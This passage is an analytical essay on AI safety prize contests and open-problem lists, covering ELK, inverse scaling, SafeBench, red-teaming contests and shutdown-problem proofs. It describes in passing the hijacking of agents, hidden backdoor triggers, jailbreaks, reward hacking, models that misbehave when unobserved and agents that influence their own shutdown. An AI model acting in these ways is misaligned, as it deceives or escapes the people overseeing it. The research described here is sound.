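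More than half the credited entries in the table belong to one family. With so much overlap, the 197 entries, in about seventeen families, amount to far fewer than 197 independent attempts. The contest's design probably contributed to the overlap. Everyone started from the same long document with the same worked examples, and the center described in the rules which directions it thought most promising. It suspected that better data wouldn't be enough, and asked for methods that looked inside the model. That guidance kept people from wasting time on weak ideas, but it must also have led many of them to similar proposals.

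Convergence has some value of its own, because an overlooked easy answer becomes less likely when dozens of capable people look for one and keep returning to ideas that the center has already broken. In April 2022, after about nine months on the problem, Xu thought the work had mostly ruled out a simple trick. The contest deserves only part of the credit for that, since the center had been testing ideas itself for months. Xu still gave perhaps a one in three chance of a full solution in the worst case.

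Critics also questioned whether ELK was the right problem. One participant, in a later review, thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they would probably reduce the risk than to discard any that failed in some imaginable world. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* quotes an objection from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that an AI's abilities might suddenly leap ahead. The reporter might then lose track of the AI's concepts, and if it did keep up, it would be another powerful AI that had to be kept honest. ELK's defenders can answer that a worst-case solution should cover strange concepts too, but it is harder to show that a strategy tested only on paper would keep the reporter honest through a sudden leap.

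### What happened to the people

The contest probably helped its entrants more than it advanced the theory. The participant who wrote the review had recently moved to Berkeley and entered to learn about the field. According to the review, ELK was one of the main topics of conversation among people there interested in AI safety during January and February 2022. They swapped training strategies over meals and went on weekend retreats devoted to the problem. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly 500 or more.

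Those figures are one person's impression, and engaging with a problem may mean only reading part of a document and discussing it casually. But the review also describes a specific case, a friend whom the reviewer invited to Berkeley to work on ELK. She stayed to build up her technical skills and later became a research resident at Anthropic, where she worked on overseeing models' reasoning. The reviewer's best guess was that the invitation had sped this up considerably.

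Less successful entrants could benefit too. One commented on *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that they had spent a lot of time in what seemed to be blind alleys, but had picked up some basics of modern machine learning.

Karnofsky's entry suggests that the barrier to entry was low. He spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest, and he had never written machine learning code or worked through a machine learning textbook. He had discussed drafts of the problem with the people who wrote it, so he wasn't a typical outsider. Even so, in most experimental fields, someone with his background couldn't produce prize-winning work in under a week.

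The reviewer also complained that the document was long and dense, and that it left people unsure whether ELK was the whole alignment problem or part of it, and what would remain to be done if somebody solved it. The reviewer had some sympathy for the argument that ELK had reduced independent thinking about alignment. A contest that gives a new group of researchers a shared language tends to do this, particularly when they have few other concrete problems to try.

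Several winners went on to prominent jobs in the field. Jacob Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 for another. He later joined the center and was its vice-president of research when Christiano returned as executive director (*Returning to ARC*, 2026). The contest existed mostly to find recruits, and Hilton's hiring is its clearest success on record. But he was already a researcher at OpenAI, where he had overlapped with Christiano, so the center might well have hired him without a contest.

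Marks was a doctoral student in mathematics when he entered, and Adam Jermyn, who won with a compression proposal, was an astrophysicist. Both later became researchers at Anthropic, as did Hoagy Cunningham, one of the sixteen in the largest family. Beth Barnes, credited jointly with Nate Thomas, built a team at the center, and the team became METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems.

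These careers suggest that the contest was good at identifying talented people. They are weaker evidence that it brought new talent into the field, because many winners already had ties to it. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, who won as a team, were at DeepMind. Jermyn and Marks are more plausible examples of people the contest recruited, though anyone willing to spend days on a document about Bayes nets was probably already leaning toward the field.

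### Where ELK stands now

Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 toward a solution, or toward a clear sense of why the problem was hard. They did not fully achieve either, and the Alignment Research Center moved to a different approach. In November 2022, its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applied the new approach to the earlier example of the diamond and the cameras. Researchers would find an explanation of why the model predicts a diamond on screen in ordinary cases, when the diamond really is there. They would then flag any case in which the model made the same prediction for a different reason.

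This needs a precise account of what counts as an explanation of a neural network's behaviour, and most of the Alignment Research Center's later work has gone into finding one. In October 2024, Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described most of the approaches in the original ELK document as "alternatives that we are no longer pursuing". The contest had asked people to extend that document, so much of what it collected belongs to a line of work the center has dropped.

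Researchers usually estimate a network's average behaviour by sampling, which means running it on many inputs, but this can miss rare and dangerous behaviour. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center adopted a more measurable goal. A good explanation should let a researcher estimate the average from the network's internal numbers, at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. The center's *Competing with sampling* argued that this goal was more concrete than earlier ones and more directly tied to useful applications. In 2026, the center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that beats sampling on wide, simple networks with random weights, without running the network.

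Trained models are much harder, and getting from there back to the diamond problem is harder still. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, also from 2026, nobody has turned the hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work has mostly been set aside. Christiano gave the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. Xu's earlier estimate of one in three isn't directly comparable, because the goals have changed since then. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimated that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers were working on the current approach in 2025.

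Outside the center, EleutherAI, a research group that works openly on language models, took up ELK as a practical project on what trained models know. The project, described in EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, differed considerably from the original contest, which required no experiments. A visitor to the center in 2025 recalled in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ELK had made sense as philosophy but had been hard to translate into experiments on current models.

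In May 2026 the center launched another contest with almost the reverse design. Entrants write a program that reads the weights of a random network and estimates its average output. A computer scores the program on its error and on how much of a fixed computing budget it uses. The final ranking is based on networks that entrants have never seen, according to AIcrowd, which hosts the contest. The planned prizes are $80,000 for the three best scores and $20,000 for the entry that most advances the center's research, a choice that still requires human judgment. Entrants may use language models as much as they like.

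The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* described earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". ELK was the center's main focus in 2022, so its contest was presumably one of the more pedagogical ones. The new contest replaces teaching with a numerical score that anyone can try to improve. For the final phase, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and twice as deep as in the original announcement, and submissions closed on October 17, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

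## What have other AI safety contests produced?

ELK entrants submitted arguments, and entrants to the Alignment Research Center's 2026 contest submitted programs. Other AI safety contests have collected essays, datasets, benchmarks and attacks on working models. The type of submission affects how organisers can judge entries and how much of the work other researchers can use afterwards.

### Essays and ideas

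Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano opened the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017. People sent in articles on alignment, on subjects of their own choosing. The first round lasted under two months and drew over 40 entries, so the organisers paid out $15,000 where they had planned $5,000, as Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* lists all four rounds:

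| Round | Entries | Awards | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

Average prize money per entry was more than five times higher in the last round than in the first, but the number of entries had fallen by three quarters. In the last round's *Announcement* (2019), Mowshowitz and Slepnev said they were stopping because of this decline. Slepnev added in the comments that nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, that prestige was the stronger incentive, and that a contest with fewer entries offers less prestige. Continuing would mainly have taken up the organisers' time, and he found it no fun to work on a project that wasn't growing.

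One commenter thought the number of entries would have levelled off, since fewer rivals meant a better chance of winning. The last two rounds, with 12 and 10 entries, fit that prediction, but two rounds are too few to confirm it. Other commenters said they had lost interest because the winners looked like professionals who would have done the work anyway.

That complaint doesn't fit every winner. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave the third round's first prize of $7,500 to Vanessa Kosoy for an essay setting out her learning-theoretic approach to alignment. Kosoy later commented that without the prize she probably wouldn't have written it, or would have written it much later, because she disliked publishing anything without substantial theorems. ALTER's 2023 prize was for contributions to the same research agenda.

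Open Philanthropy paid far more for essays in its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, which invited challenges to its own views on AI risk. It received 135 submissions and awarded two first prizes of $50,000 each. The announcement listed ways an essay could inform a judge's thinking, such as changing a probability estimate. An organiser later told a commenter that he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as having moved the judges' views "a ton". That is a modest result by the contest's own standard, though the prizes may have encouraged people to write down criticisms that other readers found useful.

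In 2022 AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 across two contests with narrower questions, and Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to support one of them. The first was about goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. For example, an agent trained on video game levels where a coin is always at the right-hand end may keep running right when someone moves the coin. The second was about the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that shuts down when a person presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

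The organisers thought neither problem was defined well enough to grade precisely, so they relied on judges. AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions. It gave seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $66,000. The judges sometimes rewarded understanding more than a usable idea. John Wentworth wrote that one $11,000 winner's proposal wasn't particularly promising but showed an unusually strong grasp of part of the problem.

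Two winners of the shutdown contest submitted proofs. Elliott Thornley won the top prize of $16,000 for theorems showing that, under certain conditions, more useful agents try to influence the shutdown button in more situations. As a solution, he proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down at different times.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two sensible-looking rules conflict. Under one rule, if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected score. Under the other, the agent prefers any action that scores better both if shutdown happens and if it doesn't, so it never pays to influence the button. Four actions are enough to produce the conflict, for example:

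| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| D | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |

A beats B whether or not shutdown happens, and C beats D in the same way. The agent prefers B to C because both carry the same chance of shutdown and B has the higher expected score, and it prefers D to A for the same reason. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so it has no best choice.

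Anyone can check this in a few minutes, but it is much harder to judge how much closer it brings researchers to a working off switch. Nate Soares, who judged the entry, expected it to help in analysing proposals, because every proposal must break one of the two rules.

Another $6,000 went to a paper on using language models to write tests for other language models. Its authors had generated 154 datasets, some of which showed larger models behaving worse. The project was substantial, and the contest probably did little to bring it about. Ethan Perez, one of the authors, had also helped to run a contest for examples of larger models doing worse.

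### Datasets on which larger models do worse

Language models usually improve as developers give them more parameters, data and computing power. The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran in 2022 with funding from Open Philanthropy, invited people to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules and results. Entrants submitted at least 300 questions with answers, evidence that performance fell as GPT-3 models got larger, and an argument that the task mattered.

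Most winning tasks were multiple choice, and the organisers penalised a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. One question asked for 93786.33378597 to two significant digits and offered 94000 and 93786.33. A small model that can't do the task might give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69. A larger one that has learned to round to two decimal places might give the right answer, 94000, a probability of only 0.2, for a penalty of 1.61.

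The organisers took two precautions against misleading datasets. They tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which entrants couldn't use to select unusually favourable questions. They also had people check a sample of the answers in each winning task, because a true-or-false quiz with the answers swapped would also show inverse scaling. The checkers agreed with the submitted answers 98% to 100% of the time.

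The first round received 50 submissions and the second 49. Entrants got feedback after the first round and could improve their work for the second. The organisers had budgeted $250,000 for ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. They awarded only eleven third prizes, worth $55,000 in total. A mechanical test checked for the trend, but the larger prizes depended on a judgment about importance. McKenzie and colleagues explain that although many tasks showed the trend, none demonstrated a serious real-world consequence convincingly enough.

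*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) soon cast doubt on the trend by testing the eleven tasks on PaLM, a Google model trained with about five times as much computing as any in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. As models grew, performance on six others fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. When a single worked example was added to the question, performance on the remaining four no longer simply declined.

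Wei and colleagues suggested that these tasks contain an easier task that distracts the model. In the rounding example, a small model can do neither kind of rounding, a medium one can round to decimal places, and a large one can do what the question asks. They also warned that a model whose performance recovers hasn't necessarily solved the task. On several tasks the largest model still did no better than the smallest, or was close to guessing.

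The contest's headline trend partly reversed, but the reversals were a discovery in their own right. They showed that researchers can't safely extend a trend from small models to large ones, and the prize datasets helped to produce that finding. McKenzie and colleagues also found a task with the opposite pattern, in which models got better and then worse, as they grew, at ignoring instructions that an attacker had slipped into a text.

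Researchers were still building on the idea years later. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites the prize's datasets and presents tasks on which models do worse when they spend longer reasoning. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 115 problems from five standard test sets, about 8% of the problems examined. It is less clear how much of this work would have happened without the prize, since researchers had published examples of inverse scaling before it.

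### SafeBench

SafeBench was a contest for benchmarks that measure AI risks. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety ran it from March 2024 to April 2025 with $250,000 from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. It received nearly 100 submissions and awarded all the money, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. Four judges, listed by the Center for AI Safety as Zico Kolter, Mark Greaves, Bo Li and Dan Hendrycks, chose the eight winners.

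| Benchmark | Prize | What it tests | Paper first public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Whether a model can solve 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions | August 2024 |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether attackers can hijack an AI agent through the data it reads | June 2024 |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How well various methods of planting hidden triggers in a model work | August 2024 |
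| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether an agent can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications | March 2025 |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether tricks that defeat a text model's safeguards also work on models that accept images | April 2024 |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether a method can detect, from a model's internals alone, that it misbehaves when unlikely to be caught | May 2024 |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | How much a model knows about itself and its circumstances | July 2024 |
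| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether a model can find and correct mistakes in biology lab protocols | August 2024 |

SafeBench probably caused little of this work. The Center for AI Safety's *$250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement* excluded benchmarks released before March 25, 2024, but accepted finished papers published after that date, even if the research had started earlier. The JailBreakV paper appeared nine days after the contest opened, so its creators must already have done most of the work. Seven of the eight papers were public before the February 2025 deadline.

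Cybench came out of two Stanford research groups, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. AgentDojo's creators presented it at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, before it won, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*. Academic groups build such benchmarks without prizes. CVE-Bench's paper came out just after the deadline, which fits the contest's schedule best, but that is weak evidence that the prize prompted it.

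The winners are still useful. The American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had all used Cybench to test advanced models before it won, so the prize did not cause them to adopt it. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a practical guide to such tests, also includes it. Models have improved so much since 2024, however, that Cybench may no longer distinguish between the strongest ones.

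A widely used benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed reduced safety to a pass or fail rate, which ignores how bad each failure is. For example, halving a model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm the model does.

### Attacks, interpretability and theory since 2025

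Several recent contests have paid people to make models misbehave, which is known as red-teaming. Red-teaming is easier to judge than most safety research because an attack either works or doesn't. In a 2025 contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI, 161 people shared $171,800 for getting AI agents to break their rules. The top five entrants all finished with 924 successful attacks, so speed decided their order. The contest also produced a benchmark built from the attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) used it to show that more capable models were hardly any better at resisting attack.

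OpenAI's red-teaming contest for its open-weight gpt-oss model, also in 2025, relied more on human judges. It drew more than 600 submissions, and jurors from leading AI companies volunteered to assess them, according to a prize-winner, ndurner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. Fifteen teams later presented their work. A panel could look for kinds of failure that nobody had listed in advance, but this took a lot of expert time.

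Amazon combined a prize with a grant. Each university team in its 2025 contest on secure AI coding received $250,000 in sponsorship (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so teams did not have to risk a year of unpaid work. Some teams built automated attackers, and others built coding assistants that had to resist them. Amazon penalised assistants that refused harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything is safe but not useful. Automated tools and expert reviewers scored the teams. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) introduces the papers that the teams published on their methods.

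The company Martian has offered $1 million for progress in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Martian focused the prize on models that write code, partly because researchers can test code to see whether an explanation of the model holds up. The company doesn't appear to have named any winners.

The Alignment Research Center's White-Box Estimation Challenge is the best-documented example of how a numerical score affects a contest. Entrants estimate a random network's average output. The center had strongly expected the best possible algorithms to work from the network's weights without sampling. In the first phase, which offered $50,000 in prizes and used 32-layer networks, the best entries mostly relied on sampling.

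*A technique census of Phase 1*, written by one entrant in August 2026, surveyed everything that competitors had published about the first phase. It reports that the center's more advanced method loses most of its advantage as networks get deeper, with its gain falling from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32. The organisers had to change both the task and the rules for the second phase so that a high score would measure what they intended. AIcrowd announced networks half as deep and four times as wide, which made methods like the center's more competitive, and banned any calculation that the contest's meter couldn't count.

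The census also reports that the leaders revealed little. One competitor looked at 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 had beaten their own, nearly all without a published explanation. The census concludes that "score prizes reward silence". The organisers' answers are themselves estimates from about a billion samples, and the leaders' errors were so small that their entries might partly have been matching the random error in those answers. When the second phase opened, AIcrowd was still re-testing first-phase entries on private networks, which should help to settle this.

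The Alignment Research Center had planned for some of these problems. Its discretionary prize for advancing the research also ran in the first phase, when it was worth $10,000. The center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* said a written explanation would greatly improve an entrant's chances. Most of what outsiders know about the first phase comes from entrants who wrote one.

### Do scored contests work better?

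A reasonable standard comes from the conference NeurIPS, whose 2026 guidelines ask competitions for scientific insight and lasting resources, "not just a leaderboard". The contests divided the work between mechanical checks and human judges in very different ways:

| Contest | Mechanical checks | Left to judges |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | None | Everything |
| Alignment Awards | None, though a reader could verify the proofs | Originality and promise |
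| Inverse Scaling Prize | Whether larger models did worse, including on private models | Importance, novelty and coverage |
| SafeBench | None of the main criteria | Clarity, ease of measurement and the value of progress |
| Gray Swan and UK AISI | Number and speed of successful attacks | Little in the main ranking |
| Amazon Nova AI Challenge | Automated tests of code and refusals | Expert review of the same qualities |
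| White-Box Estimation Challenge | Error for a given amount of computing | Contribution prizes and suspected rule-breaking |

Scoring lets a contest handle thousands of submissions, whereas a few dozen strained the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize. Entrants also get quick feedback, and newcomers get the same treatment as famous researchers.

A prize problem can go unsolved even when a correct solution would be easy to recognise. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center offered a prize for two such problems, both about filling in the missing entries of a matrix, and nobody found a complete solution. The center's *Matrix completion prize results* announced three partial awards of $500 and concluded that the problems were hard and probably had no simple solution that the center had missed.

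Judged contests have also produced work that lasted. Kosoy's essay is the clearest case of a prize that seems to have caused something important later, and no automatic test could have identified it in 2018. SafeBench's judges selected benchmarks that serious institutions use, although most of the projects they chose from already existed.

These results only partly support the claim that contests work best where a submission can be scored. Scoring works well when success on the test is itself what the sponsor wants, as with a successful attack on a model that people use. It works less well when the score is a proxy for understanding, as it was in the White-Box challenge. The Inverse Scaling Prize's organisers used a mechanical test to discard weak entries, then asked people which of the rest mattered. That seems a better model for most safety problems than scoring or human judgment alone,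 but these contests differed so much in money, subject and timing that comparing them can't isolate the effect of scoring.

What entrants had to submit may matter as much as how the organisers ranked it. Other researchers could reuse the inverse scaling datasets even after the original trend had partly reversed, but they can learn almost nothing from a record score if its author keeps the method private. SafeBench avoided this problem by requiring winners to publish their code and data, with exceptions for dangerous material. A sponsor of a scored contest could do the same.

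## Do published lists of open problems change what researchers work on?

An open-problem list usually offers no money, so the expected prize pV is zero and the entry condition pV + b > c becomes b > c. A researcher then takes up a problem if what she gains from the work itself, b, exceeds what she gives up to do it, c.

A list can shorten a newcomer's search for a project that is unsolved, feasible and worth doing, which may otherwise take months. It can also make the listed problems more rewarding to work on. A student who picks a problem from a list by well-known researchers can point to the list when a supervisor asks why the topic matters. A reviewer from another field can look up what specialists would count as progress. And if people use the same names for the same problems, they can find one another's work.

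### The main lists

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out five problems. They illustrated them with an office-cleaning robot instead of superintelligence scenarios, which they thought led to needless speculation. The robot might knock over a vase to clean faster (negative side effects), or disable its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It can't ask people about every object it might throw away (scalable oversight). It shouldn't experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

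Amodei and colleagues also described approaches to each problem and their flaws. To prevent side effects, a designer could penalise the robot by d(sₜ, s₀), the distance between the present state of the room and its starting state, but the robot would then also try to stop people from moving anything. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, though suddenly standing still could cause harm if the robot was carrying a heavy box. As a first experiment, they suggested having an agent move a block through a room full of vases. The layout would change each time, and the agent would not be told to avoid breaking the vases.

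Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) covered a wider range of problems in less detail. Its four headings were robustness to rare events and attacks, monitoring, alignment, and "systemic safety", which means using machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks. For each topic, the paper explained why it mattered and suggested directions, mostly as things researchers "could" do.

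Neel Nanda published *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in December 2022. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a neural network has learned. Nanda wrote mainly for newcomers and graded the problems from A, which a beginner with some preparation might finish in a few days to two weeks, to D, an ambitious but rough idea. A reader then put the problems in a table, described in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability*, to help people find projects and collaborators and avoid duplicating work. A similar public table, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has 339 rows.

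More recent lists have had many more authors. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) names 18 challenges and poses more than 200 research questions about them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has more than two dozen authors from AI companies, nonprofits and universities, including Nanda. It groups the problems into improving the methods, applying them to particular goals, and dealing with social and political questions. The review is meant to set priorities for a whole field, so most of its problems are too broad for a beginner to finish in two weeks.

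Funders now publish lists too, and usually offer support with them. Examples include Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, UK AISI's Alignment Project and the 2026 calls from Thinking Machines and Coefficient Giving. If researchers take up these problems, it will be hard to tell whether they did so because of the description or the money.

### The first day on a listed problem

One of Nanda's A-grade problems is to find out how a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, sorts a list of fixed length. The entry specifies the input format: a start marker, four numbers, a middle marker, and the same numbers in sorted order.

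A researcher could have a program that generates millions of examples by lunchtime, and might have a small model that sorts correctly by evening. She could then look at which input numbers the model uses to produce each output, and disable its parts one at a time to see which are necessary. She knows the correct output for every input, and the table shows whether anyone has already reported doing this.

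Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, asked for models that assert only what they believe. They suggested that researchers catch models being inconsistent, and "concretize what it means for models to assert their true beliefs". In a day, a researcher could write a hundred questions, phrase each in two ways, and count how often a model contradicts itself. The result would be hard to interpret, because a model that contradicts itself may have misread one of the phrasings, and a model that is consistent may have told the same lie twice. The dishonest reporter in the ELK problem would do well on this test, since it consistently says what a person would believe. The researcher would then have to work out what a model's belief is, which might take months.

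The second problem matters far more. Sorting four numbers doesn't require a neural network, and Nanda offered such exercises largely as practice. A precise list can therefore attract a lot of work that does more to train researchers than to make AI safer. The block-and-vases experiment is a reasonable compromise, because someone can start it on the first day and it represents a problem that real robots will have.

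### Signs of uptake

The best count for any of these lists comes from Manifold's prediction market *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). In July 2023, 12 of Nanda's problems had work listed against them. On January 1, 2025, the market's creator counted 29, so people had added work on 17 more problems in about 17 months. Manifold reported the 29 as 14% of 200 problems, but they are about 9% of the 339 rows in the public table.

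Despite the market's title, "solved" meant only that somebody had linked a post or paper. The count could therefore overstate progress, or understate it by missing work that nobody reported. The public table has a column where people can say what they are working on. It shows twelve sign-ups between April 2023 and April 2024, five of them by one person.

One example of uptake is a B-grade problem on the list, in which Nanda asked whether someone could reverse-engineer a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers. Ten months later, Quirke and Barez (2023) did much of this in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*. Their model handled each digit of the answer in a mostly separate stream, working from left to right. From this they predicted, and tests confirmed, that it would struggle with sums such as 445 + 555, where a carry from the last column has to pass through all the other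 columns before the first digit of the answer is known.

*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) extended this work. It describes 46 small models trained with many more of these awkward carries. Many of the models got over 99.999% of answers right, and the paper also gives evidence about the algorithm they use.

This may be a success for the list. But in their related-work section, Quirke and Barez trace the problem to an earlier article by Nanda and Lieberum, who had noticed that models learn each digit of a sum separately, and they don't mention the list there. Nanda was also writing tutorials, building software and giving talks at the time, and told one audience that the talk was partly an ad for the list (*Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*). Nanda clearly helped steer people toward this kind of work, but nobody can say how much of that was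 due to the list.

More later work can be traced to the 2016 list. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the list's problems into simple simulated worlds for testing agents. In one, the agent must get from one place to another without doing anything irreversible, which is close to the list's proposed experiment with a block and vases. By 2020 researchers were publishing methods for avoiding side effects, one of the list's headings. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) cites the list by Amodei and colleagues, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) moves beyond the simplest worlds, as they had recommended.

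*AI Safety Gridworlds* also hints at which problems the list affected most. It includes four of the five problems on the 2016 list but credits the list only for side effects. For reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift, it cites other work, some from as early as 2009. Amodei and colleagues had said that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature, while side effects had received less attention. Side effects is therefore the best candidate for a problem that the list brought to researchers' attention, although the list itself pointed to an earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents".

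There is stronger evidence that the lists gave researchers a shared vocabulary. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the 2016 paper a landmark and uses its five problems to introduce the field. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains safety through the cleaning robot example, then turns to Hendrycks and colleagues for a wider definition. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) uses all four headings from the 2021 list. These are changes in how people describe the field, which are easier to make than changes in their daily work.

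### Why citations don't show steering

Researchers often cite a well-known list in the first paragraph of a paper to show that their topic is respectable. Many had chosen the topic before they looked for something to cite. The citation may help them get published, but it doesn't mean that the list changed their plans.

People who write lists of open problems know the field well and tend to include problems that are about to become important. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects and reward hacking to matter more as AI systems became more autonomous. If they were right, research on both would have grown even without their list. Citations to the list therefore do little to show whether it drew researchers to these problems or only predicted the growth.

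Lists also include problems that their authors are already working on. The 2016 section on scalable oversight draws heavily on an informal essay that one of the six authors had already written, so that person's later work on oversight would be poor evidence that the list changed what anyone worked on.

A better test would compare listed problems with similar ones that the authors considered and left out. Suppose papers on the listed problems rise from 5 a year to 20, and papers on the others rise from 5 to 15. The listed problems gained 15 papers a year, but 10 of those probably reflect growth in the whole field, which leaves 5 that the list might have caused. Researchers might otherwise have written some of those 5 about the unlisted problems.

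Nobody seems to have done this for an AI safety list. It would be fairly easy, particularly if the authors kept their discarded drafts. Asking researchers how they found their topics would be even easier, though they may not remember.

### How lists work in mathematics

Mathematicians have relied on lists for much longer. In 1963 Rob Kirby, then a graduate student, heard John Milnor present the seven most important open problems in topology, the study of deformable shapes. Six years later Kirby proved most cases of the last one. According to Quanta Magazine's *A New Agenda for Low-Dimensional Topology* (2024), his university promoted him straight to full professor and doubled his salary, and he partly credits Milnor's list for his early success.

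Kirby published a list of 80 problems in 1978, and it helped to set the agenda in his part of topology for decades. It worked partly because mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, and they give jobs and prizes to people who solve problems on famous lists. In the entry condition, b is therefore large even though nobody has offered any money. Someone who makes progress on model honesty can't count on other researchers agreeing that it is progress, or on being promoted for it.

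Even in mathematics, lists of open problems go out of date. Kirby published a second version of his list in 1997, and in October 2023 a few dozen mathematicians met to begin a third. Most of the old problems were still unsolved, but many had gone out of fashion. As Quanta Magazine points out, mathematicians decide socially which conjectures are important, even though the truth of a conjecture is objective.

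Kirby waited 19 years before revising his list. Nanda stopped recommending his as a source of problems in July 2024, after about 19 months, because it didn't cover newer topics such as sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. A list for AI safety probably needs somebody whose job is to maintain it.

### When AI works through the list

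In 2026 AI systems became much better than people at using these lists. The mathematician Paul Erdős left 1,179 conjectures, and Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) reported in February that AI had helped settle around 100 of them. At first it mainly found existing solutions to similar problems. On October 6, OpenAI released solutions to 372 problems from about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that the average computing used was equivalent to about three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models.

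That is about 9% of the problems in a matter of weeks. After two years, people had reported work of any kind on the same share of the problems in Nanda's table. The AI also had to meet a much higher standard, since it had to produce a proof rather than a link to a blog post. In December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* looked at the 100 open problems that papers mention most and found that 32 had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

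Many mathematicians were unhappy about this. In September, winners of the Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics, published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). According to Hindustan Times, 28 medallists signed it. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. Peter Woit of Columbia University similarly argued in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians earn credit for solving well-known problems because this used to require new understanding, and that an AI company can now collect the credit without supplying much new understanding.

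The Defector essay *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* adds that good conjectures are in limited supply. People come up with new ones while struggling with old ones, so if AI does the struggling, good conjectures may run out.

It is too early to know whether that will happen. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to an Erdős conjecture from 1946. A week later, human mathematicians adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). At least in that case, people learned something useful from the answer.

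### What this means for safety problems

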